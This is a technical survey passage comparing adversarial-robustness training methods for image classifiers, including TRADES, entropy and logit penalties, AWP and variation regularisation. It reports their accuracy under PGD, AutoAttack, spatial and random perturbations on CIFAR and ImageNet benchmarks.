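| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On a wide residual network with $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered TRADES's accuracy only to 56.43%, but AutoAttack later reduced it to 53.08%.

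Much of that lead came from other differences in training. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) trained both methods on the same wide architecture with the same schedule. Under PGD-20, standard adversarial training scored 56.32% and TRADES scored 56.30%. Under AutoAttack, they scored 51.92% and 53.07%, so the divergence term in TRADES seems to add about one percentage point.

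### When TRADES masks gradients

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 repeatedly, changing only the random seed. One typical network was 24.4% accurate under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another was 28.7% accurate under PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack, so the network that looked better under PGD was only about half as robust. The gradient-free Square attack alone cut the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, a clear sign of masked gradients.

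A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under the Square attack. The table shows how many of the ten runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1.

| $\beta$ | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. Instability was more common on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one of six runs was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none at 3 or 6. These runs kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training, as is usual, the three CIFAR-100 runs at $\beta = 3$ were stable, but all three at $\beta = 1$ still showed gradient masking, with average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

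When a run became unstable, its training accuracy on perturbed images jumped, sometimes above its accuracy on clean ones. Li and colleagues think that the network overfits to the perturbations TRADES finds during training, and that gradient attacks then have difficulty changing its logits. In the batches where the instability began, the gradient of the divergence term with respect to the weights spiked, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady.

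Some runs recovered without help after an unusually large weight update, and the proposed remedy tries to provoke such an update. After each epoch, it checks whether PGD has converged by computing

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; (x + \delta - x^k)^\top \nabla_x L(x^k)$$

where $x^k$ is the image on which the attack ended. This score, called FOSC (first-order stationary condition), is zero if the attack has converged. A high score means that, by a linear estimate, the loss could still rise a lot within the budget. If the score passes a threshold, the method rules out that epoch's network as the final model and adds Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. For the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as for ordinary runs.

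Li and colleagues found no unstable runs on CIFAR-10 at $\beta = 6$, so their conclusion that nobody should fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline for multi-class classifiers is too sweeping for that setting. Where instability does occur, AutoAttack exposes it. The greater risk is in choosing which epoch's network to keep, because researchers often pick the one with the highest accuracy under PGD, and that rule favours a network with masked gradients.

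### Adding entropy maximisation

Jin and colleagues found that entropy maximisation alone gave CIFAR-10 networks almost no protection against attacks at 8/255. They also combined it with adversarial training, using batches of half clean and half adversarial images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a ResNet-18.

| Attack | Adversarial training | With entropy maximisation | With label smoothing | TRADES |
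|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.47% | 87.87% | 88.31% | 84.01% |
| PGD-40 on cross-entropy, 8/255 | 43.03% | 45.95% | 44.79% | 46.74% |
| PGD-40 on logits, 8/255 | 43.63% | 44.52% | 43.75% | 45.78% |
| PGD-40 on cross-entropy, 16/255 | 10.26% | 19.56% | 18.30% | 15.27% |
| PGD-40 on logits, 16/255 | 10.66% | 17.79% | 17.09% | 14.47% |

Entropy maximisation adds 2.92 points at 8/255 and 9.30 at 16/255 when the attack uses cross-entropy, and 0.89 and 7.13 points when it uses the logits.

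The attack's loss matters because the penalty changes the probabilities that cross-entropy depends on. Entropy maximisation favours outputs in which the nine wrong classes are equally likely. Cross-entropy then raises all nine equally, although the attacker needs only one to overtake the true class. A loss on the logit gap concentrates on the most likely wrong class. Cross-entropy was the slightly stronger attack on the network without the penalty, so using it for both networks overstates the penalty's benefit. Taking the lower of each network's two scores gives gains of about 1.5 points at 8/255 and 7.5 at 16/255. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, switching to the logit loss cut the gain from 6.5 points to 2.8.

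Jin and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that used cross-entropy with smoothed labels and searched for the best smoothing factor. The penalised network kept 45.05% accuracy against it at 8/255, which was higher than its accuracy against the plain attack on the logits. Other checks were more reassuring. Random search found no adversarial examples for the images that survived PGD, and large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero. Jin and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results.

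Combined with adversarial training, the penalty changed the gradients much as it did alone, but it bent the surface less. The ratio of the logit gap to its steepest rate of change rose from 0.64 to 2.99, while the error of the linear approximation, relative to the predicted change in the logits, rose only from 4.6 to 5.4. But accuracy under a Euclidean attack of size 0.5 rose by only 2.3 points, so the ratio again greatly overstated the gain.

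Part of the improvement may come from reduced overfitting. During long adversarial training, accuracy under attack on test images often peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then declines. Jin and colleagues trained for 120 epochs without early stopping, so their baseline had probably declined from its peak. Early stopping may improve robustness more than any penalty in this section. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) lists two published PGD-20 results for adversarial training of wide CIFAR-10 networks, 47.04% for the original recipe and 56.80% for a later one with early stopping.

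Adding entropy maximisation to TRADES raised clean accuracy by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under 40-step PGD at 8/255 fell from 46.74% to 46.43%. TRADES already encourages small logits, so the extra penalty may have little further effect.

### Averaging the loss around each image

Jagatap and colleagues' own method, ATENT (adversarial training with entropy), has nothing to do with prediction entropy. The name comes from Entropy-SGD, a training method that favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss. ATENT applies the idea to images, and replaces the worst loss within the budget with an average over a neighbourhood:

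$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q}\big[L(\theta, x', y)\big], \qquad q(x') \propto \exp\!\Big(L(\theta, x', y) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|x' - x\|_2^2\Big)$$

The distribution $q$ gives more weight to points that have a high loss and lie close to the image. A large $\gamma$ concentrates $q$ on the image itself, which gives ordinary training, and a small $\gamma$ lets it spread.

Training can't compute this average exactly, so it estimates it from points sampled with Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the image up the loss gradient, pulls it back towards the original and adds random noise. Apart from the noise, this is gradient ascent with a soft limit on distance. The version for $\ell_\infty$ budgets clips the change instead of pulling the image back. In the main experiments the noise was at most about a quarter of a grey level, so the method was very close to PGD training, and it takes about as much computation.

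ATENT and TRADES also have similar results. On a wide CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, accuracy under PGD-20 was 57.23% for ATENT, 56.61% for TRADES and 57.39% for MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently. TRADES was slightly ahead of ATENT under a C&W attack (62.67% against 62.34%) and DeepFool (58.15% against 57.21%).

The journal version of *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (2022) stresses that ATENT came first or second in every test and infers that it generalises better across attacks. Margins of a point or less are weak evidence for this, especially since Jagatap and colleagues tried several stopping points and reported the best. The C&W attack was also weak, as ATENT was five points more accurate under it than under PGD. These comparisons did not include AutoAttack.

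### Flat in the weights or flat in the input

Entropy-SGD and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) both look for weights around which the loss surface is flat when the images stay fixed. At each step, SAM finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses it to update the original weights. Researchers designed both methods to improve accuracy on new clean data.

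A loss surface can be flat with respect to the weights but steep with respect to the pixels. For a single image $x$ and a fully connected first layer with weights $W$, changing the pixels by $\delta$ has the same effect as adding $W\delta x^\top / \|x\|_2^2$ to the weights. Each image needs its own weight change, but methods such as SAM look for one change that raises the average loss over a batch. They can therefore find a flat surface even if every image in the batch has an adversarial example nearby.

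Jagatap and colleagues tested Entropy-SGD without adversarial training on MNIST. Under PGD-20 with a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 1.17%, compared with 0.97% for ordinary training. Under a Euclidean attack of size 2, its accuracy was 19.12%, slightly below the 19.40% for ordinary training.

Flatness in weight space is more useful once training includes adversarial images. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, finds adversarial images as usual, then changes the weights slightly to raise the loss on those images further. It trains against the image and weight changes together, with the goal of narrowing the gap between robustness on training and test images. Judging by figures from Fakorede and colleagues, AWP raised a wide CIFAR-10 network's AutoAttack accuracy from 51.92% to about 53.9%. Accuracy under the gradient-free SPSA attack rose by about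 1.5 points, so the gain does not look like gradient masking.

AWP does not guarantee a smooth loss surface in input space. Li and colleagues used it to try to smooth the jagged loss surfaces of the unstable TRADES runs, but it didn't work.

### Recent output penalties

Fakorede and colleagues add a penalty that makes the network more confident, the opposite of entropy maximisation. They measure how far the true class's probability stands from the others with a formula modelled on the standard deviation:

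$$M = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k} (p_k - p_y)^2}{C - 1}}$$

If the first class is correct, the earlier probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give an $M$ of 0.50. $M$ reaches 1 when the true class has all the probability. Training rewards a high $M$ only on adversarial images that the network classifies correctly, because on the others a wider spread could lower the true class's probability further.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a wide network at 8/255, averaged over three runs. The attack on the logits is 20-step PGD with the C&W loss.

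| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20 on logits | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.23% | 56.32% | 54.95% | 61.05% | 51.92% |
| Adversarial, with penalty | 86.11% | 56.78% | 57.49% | 62.46% | 53.57% |
| TRADES | 84.70% | 56.30% | 54.51% | 61.15% | 53.07% |
| TRADES, with penalty | 85.37% | 57.49% | 56.57% | 62.31% | 54.21% |

On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to adversarial training raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.65 points, which is well outside the variation between runs. The attack on the logits exaggerates this benefit, with a gain of 2.54 points. Unusually, this attack does less damage than PGD on cross-entropy to the network trained with the penalty, but more to the network trained without it. SPSA remains weaker than the white-box attacks. On CIFAR-100, the penalty adds 2.3 points under AutoAttack.

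Entropy maximisation and the new penalty both improved adversarial training in their designers' tests, although the first lowers confidence and the second raises it. When combined with adversarial training, a penalty can apparently help whether it raises or lowers confidence.

*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) builds on FGSM-PGK, a fast adversarial training method that penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs for the initial perturbation and for the final adversarial image. RegMix replaces this penalty with two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one in each direction, with unequal weights. The full version adds a third divergence, which pulls the output for the adversarial image towards the output for the clean one, much as TRADES does.

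| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | Clean | PGD-10 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | 82.65% | 53.39% | 51.28% | 48.93% |
| FGSM-PGK | 81.58% | 56.08% | 51.17% | 49.51% |
| RegMix, two divergences | 81.43% | 56.88% | 51.32% | 49.73% |
| RegMix, full version | 80.08% | 57.46% | 51.73% | 49.86% |

The full version beats FGSM-PGK by 1.38 points under PGD-10 but by only 0.35 under AutoAttack, and it loses 1.5 points of clean accuracy. On a wide network at 16/255, it leads FGSM-PGK by 1.25 points under PGD-10 but trails it under AutoAttack, 34.59% to 34.81%. Part of the penalty's gain therefore seems specific to PGD, though Liu and Ojha describe the improvement as significant.

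### What drives the best results

Combining penalties can raise accuracy under attack by several percentage points. Fakorede and colleagues trained their best wide network with TRADES, their own penalty and AWP. It reached 56.82% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly five points more than standard adversarial training achieved on the same architecture.

More data and larger models have improved robustness far more than penalties have. In the tests of Dent, one of the static networks, trained with extra unlabelled images, scored 59.5%. A penalty can help make use of such images, because the divergence term in TRADES needs no labels. Bartoldson and colleagues' 74% model, which leads on CIFAR-10, relied on synthetic images and a much larger training run.

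The pattern is the same on ImageNet. In 2024 the AdvXL project adversarially trained a vision transformer with roughly a billion parameters on a web dataset of more than a billion images. The model reached about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 15 points above the adversarially trained Swin Transformer.

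## Whether the gains carry over to attacks outside the tuning

A defence can lose its gain in two ways. A search with more steps and restarts may find adversarial examples that the first attack missed within the same budget. The attacker may also use a perturbation that the defence was not tuned for, such as one with a larger budget, one bounded in another norm, or one that pixel norms describe badly. A network that withstands the stronger search can still fail against these perturbations, since one that is truly robust at 8/255 may fail at 12/255.

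Adversarial training often does badly against attacks it wasn't tuned for. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255. Its accuracy was 47.47% against those attacks and 28.09% at 12/255. When the attacker could also shift pixels slightly, accuracy fell to 4.38%. It is fairer to compare a regulariser with figures like these than with perfect transfer.

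### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues wanted to limit such losses without knowing the new attack in advance. They call the attacks used in training the source and the attacks used in testing the target, and they assume that the target includes everything in the source and more. Their penalty, variation regularisation, measures how far apart a source attacker can push the network's outputs:

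$$\max_{x',\,x'' \in S(x)} \|z(x') - z(x'')\|_2$$

Here $S(x)$ contains every image the source attacker can reach from $x$. Training adds this term to the adversarial training loss and uses PGD to search for both points. Adversarial logit pairing is similar, but one of its two points is always the clean image.

Dai and colleagues first proved that moving from the source attack to the target raises the worst-case loss by at most a constant times the variation over the target. The trainer can't measure that variation, so it has to be bounded using variation over the source. They proved that such a bound exists between $\ell_p$ budgets for linear features that respond by broadly similar amounts in every direction. For neural networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved networks for each source attack, variation over the target stayed below a linear function of variation over the source,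 with a fairly small slope.

As with logit pairing, a network can lower this penalty just by shrinking its logits, so accuracy is better evidence than loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with a source budget of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$. StAdv shifts pixels and ReColor changes colours. In the rows below the source row, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both the source attack and the new one.

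| Test | $\ell_\infty$ source | With penalty | $\ell_2$ source | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.83% | 72.91% | 88.49% | 85.21% |
| Source attack | 47.47% | 48.84% | 66.65% | 67.38% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 | 28.09% | 33.69% | 6.44% | 13.43% |
| $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 24.94% | 24.38% | 34.72% | 40.74% |
| StAdv | 4.38% | 18.62% | 0.76% | 34.40% |
| ReColor | 47.47% | 48.84% | 66.52% | 67.30% |
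| All of these | 2.48% | 12.59% | 0.33% | 11.77% |

### Larger budgets

With the $\ell_\infty$ source, the penalty adds 1.4 points at the training budget and 5.6 points at 12/255. With the $\ell_2$ source, it adds 0.7 points at 0.5 and 6.0 points at 1.0. Jin and colleagues also found a larger gain at 16/255 than at 8/255 when they combined entropy maximisation with adversarial training.

The $\ell_\infty$ network loses ten points of clean accuracy in exchange for this robustness. Adversarial training at 12/255 would also trade clean accuracy for robustness at that budget, but the comparison includes no network trained that way. The penalty may therefore add little that training with a larger perturbation budget wouldn't.

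The input-gradient penalty fell further behind adversarial training as the attack budget grew. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran 100-step PGD on their penalised Swin Transformer at budgets up to 32/255, eight times the 4/255 they had designed it for. The gap stayed below ten points, but a narrow gap means little at the largest budgets, where both networks' accuracy approaches zero.

### Other norms

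Robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks need not bring robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks, or vice versa, because each budget can allow changes that the other forbids. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of an image by up to 8/255 each. Changing them all by the full amount has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 rules it out. That $\ell_2$ budget does let the attacker change a single value by half its range, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids.

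Suppose two networks each have linear logits and a logit gap of 1. Network A is slightly sensitive to every pixel value, and network B is very sensitive to just 16 of them.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the gap | 0.0125 at all 3,072 values | 1 at 16 values, 0 elsewhere |
| $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient | 38.4 | 16 |
| $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient | 0.69 | 4 |
| Smallest successful $\ell_\infty$ change | 0.026 (6.6/255) | 0.063 (16/255) |
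| Smallest successful $\ell_2$ change | 1.44 | 0.25 |

Network B withstands $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 8/255 but fails against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.5, while network A fails against the first and withstands the second. The dual norm for each kind of attack ranks the networks correctly, but a trainer who penalised the $\ell_1$ norm would choose B and one who penalised the $\ell_2$ norm would choose A.

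In trained networks, penalising one gradient norm usually gives some protection against attacks in another. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the two gradient norms rose and fell together. Finlay and Oberman penalised only the $\ell_2$ norm on ImageNet, then attacked the network in both norms. The stronger penalty raised the average $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find from 0.55 to 1.75. The same network also resisted $\ell_\infty$ attacks better, although its penalty did not target that norm. This gain was large at 2/255 but had almost vanished at 8/255.

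On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman tested each penalised network only in the norm that matched its penalty, so only adversarial training was tested in an unfamiliar norm. Their best $\ell_2$-penalised network had an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for a network adversarially trained at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.12 for an undefended one. They interpret this as evidence for the penalty. It supports adversarial training at least as strongly, because adversarial training nearly matched the penalty in a norm it had not trained for and had four points more clean accuracy.

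Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues evaluated their gradient penalty, the one with the best ImageNet figures, only under $\ell_\infty$ budgets. In one check they let PGD follow the $\ell_2$ gradient direction but kept the $\ell_\infty$ limit, so this was not an $\ell_2$ attack.

Variation regularisation improved robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks after $\ell_2$ training more than the reverse. It roughly doubled the $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-18's accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 12/255. On the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, it changed accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks by less than 1.5 points, and in one case lowered it.

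### Shifting pixels

Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change the values there by most of their range, far beyond 8/255, although the picture looks the same. For a grey image $I$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the logit gap at pixel $i$. If no pixel moves by more than $\tau$, the attacker can lower the gap by at most about

$$\tau \sum_i |g_i|\,\|\nabla I_i\|_2$$

where $\nabla I_i$ measures how quickly brightness changes across the image at that pixel. An ordinary gradient penalty gives every pixel equal weight, whereas this sum gives most weight to edges. Robust networks tend to concentrate their gradients on edges, which may be one reason why their robustness transfers so poorly to spatial attacks.

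Variation regularisation improved accuracy most against StAdv, but the size of the gain varied by dataset. With an $\ell_\infty$ source, accuracy rose from 34.27% to 42.37% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but only from 3.99% to 4.96% on CIFAR-100.

Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training. This method limits how far an attack can change an image as measured by LPIPS, which compares images using a network's internal features and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the last column counts only images that the model classifies correctly under all four of the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, StAdv and ReColor attacks.

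| LPIPS training budget | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | StAdv | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.5, with penalty | 85.1% | 31.4% | 44.9% | 24.9% |
| 1.0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% |
| 1.0, with penalty | 72.5% | 29.4% | 61.8% | 28.8% |

In this case, adding the penalty at a budget of 0.5 gives most of the combined robustness that doubling the budget gives, with 13.5 points more clean accuracy. At a budget of 1.0, the penalty adds only one point.

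### Attacks that arrive one at a time

A developer may learn of a new attack after releasing a model. Fine-tuning on that attack is quick but can destroy robustness to the older ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, try to prevent this with a penalty called adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation:

$$\max_{x' \in C(x)} \|z(x') - z(x)\|_2$$

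where $C(x)$ contains the images that the current attack can reach. It closely resembles adversarial logit pairing, except that the search looks for the largest change in the logits instead of the highest loss. Dai and colleagues proved that the difference in average loss between two attacks is limited by the sum of the largest logit changes that each can cause, up to a sampling error. Training controls only one of those two changes. The other belongs to an attack that the developer may not know yet, so the theorem gives a reason to try the penalty but no guarantee.

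A wide CIFAR-10 network was trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, then fine-tuned as StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ and ReColor attacks were added in turn. In the table, "sampled" fine-tuning draws one known attack per batch, favouring those with high loss. "Worst-case" fine-tuning runs every known attack on each image and keeps the most damaging one.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | All four | Total hours |
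|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ only | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 1.24% | 8.7 |
| $\ell_2$ only, with penalty | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 31.27% | 17.2 |
| Sampled, after all four | 86.64% | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 29.44% | 15.7 |
| Sampled, with penalty | 87.62% | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 34.92% | 26.9 |
| Worst-case, after all four | 83.64% | 66.21% | 57.53% | 37.77% | 36.02% | 26.8 |

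The penalised network trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks did better against all four attacks than the unpenalised network fine-tuned on each of them by sampling. The penalty also reduced forgetting. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered $\ell_2$ accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by under eight with it.

The penalty added 5.48 points to sampled fine-tuning, the gain that Dai and colleagues emphasise. Worst-case fine-tuning without any penalty took the same total time and was a point more accurate against the four attacks combined. The penalised network was four points more accurate on clean images and one point more accurate on average over the four attacks. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch on all the attacks beat fine-tuning.

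The increase from 2.08% to 48.23% against StAdv also needs to be checked with a stronger attack. The attack ran for 20 steps, and related logit penalties have distorted the loss surface enough to make longer gradient attacks fail. The 5.6-point gain under $\ell_\infty$ is more reliable because it was measured with the full AutoAttack ensemble.

### Benchmarks with many attacks

Four attacks are still a small sample. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks meant only for testing. Some optimise artificial snow, fog or texture, and others warp the image or alter its JPEG encoding. For each attack, the score is the network's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, pooled over six attack strengths.

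Adversarial training can score worse on this benchmark as it improves against the attack used in training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Kang and colleagues raised the $\ell_\infty$ training budget from 4 to 32. The $\ell_\infty$ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score on six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. An undefended network scored 14.0, and the best $\ell_2$-trained network scored 50.7.

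In their 2025 study, Dai and colleagues tested networks against eight ImageNet-UA attacks and the four attacks from their fine-tuning sequence. On CIFAR-10, their penalty raised average accuracy over the 12 attacks from 44.25% to 48.92% for $\ell_2$-trained networks, and from 48.66% to 50.02% for $\ell_\infty$-trained ones. The gain for the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks came entirely from StAdv and ReColor, and their average accuracy across the other ten attacks fell slightly.

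The two penalties have very similar effects. For the $\ell_\infty$-trained network, variation regularisation raised average accuracy to 50.50%. Replacing the search with uniform random noise raised it to 51.63%, but accuracy on the original $\ell_\infty$ attack fell from 50.98% to 40.59%. During fine-tuning, random noise often reduced combined robustness. When an image counted as correct only if all 12 attacks failed, no version exceeded 8.36%, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

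*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the widest comparison. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, again scoring each result relative to a network trained for that attack. The best average score was 67.76. A network trained with TRADES on $\ell_2$ attacks and a million synthetic images came second with 65.44. The extra data prevents a fair comparison with plain adversarial training.

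All the networks scored very low on their worst attacks. Perceptual adversarial training with variation regularisation came first with 3.30, and the same method without the regularisation scored 3.04. A network trained without adversarial examples, but with a penalty on the patterns of active units inside it, came third with 2.47. Dai and colleagues conclude that every defence does worse than random guessing on its worst attack, so the order of these three matters little.

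TRADES is the only one of the earlier sections' penalties on entropy, logits, gradients or curvature that appears in either benchmark's main results, so those results don't show whether the others protect against most of these attacks. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to new attacks, adds that stronger regularisation lowers clean accuracy and that researchers understand little about which attacks a defence will generalise to.

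### Random noise and common corruptions

Sensor noise, unlike an attack, does not seek out a network's weakest direction. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a randomly drawn perturbation leaves a correct label unchanged:

$$\Pr_{x' \sim p(\cdot\,|\,x)}\Big[z_y(x') > \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x')\Big]$$

The distribution $p$ has to be stated, just as a budget does. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every input value of networks A and B, the logit gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 times the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm, or 0.07 for A and 0.4 for B. This noise almost never changes A's label, and it changes B's about 0.6% of the time. Yet an attacker can fool A by changing each value by about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation.

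Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) measured both kinds of robustness in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with random perturbations at two scales. Several random-perturbation figures exceed clean accuracy, so they presumably count only images the network already classifies correctly.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Random, 0.1 | Random, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
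| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| FGSM | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 81.24% | 46.65% | 95.36% | 77.94% |
| Clean logit pairing | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

FGSM training protects well against small random perturbations but hardly at all against PGD. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that builds adversarial examples with noisy gradient steps and gives slightly less weight to those with the highest loss. Compared with PGD training, it scores 3.6 points higher against the larger random perturbations and 13.3 points lower against PGD. They accept the lower score because they aim to make errors less frequent rather than to withstand the worst case.

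The penalties help more on CIFAR-100. TRADES raised accuracy at the larger random scale from 46.90% to 56.24%, and accuracy under PGD from 22.48% to 26.74%. Clean logit pairing scored 54.53% and 22.08% on the same two tests. On CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing had 44.11% accuracy under PGD, far higher than its accuracy under strong attacks in earlier tests, so this version either includes adversarial training or was tested against a weaker attack.

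Finlay and Oberman point out that training on Gaussian noise is equivalent to penalising the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient, so that penalty should also help against random noise. The same reasoning does not cover common corruptions such as blur, fog and compression, because they change many pixels together. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their weather attacks barely affected classifiers, while optimised versions caused confident mistakes, so results on adversarial fog are weak evidence about ordinary fog. The studies of variation regularisation, continual training and gradient penalties discussed here report no tests on common corruptions in their main results.
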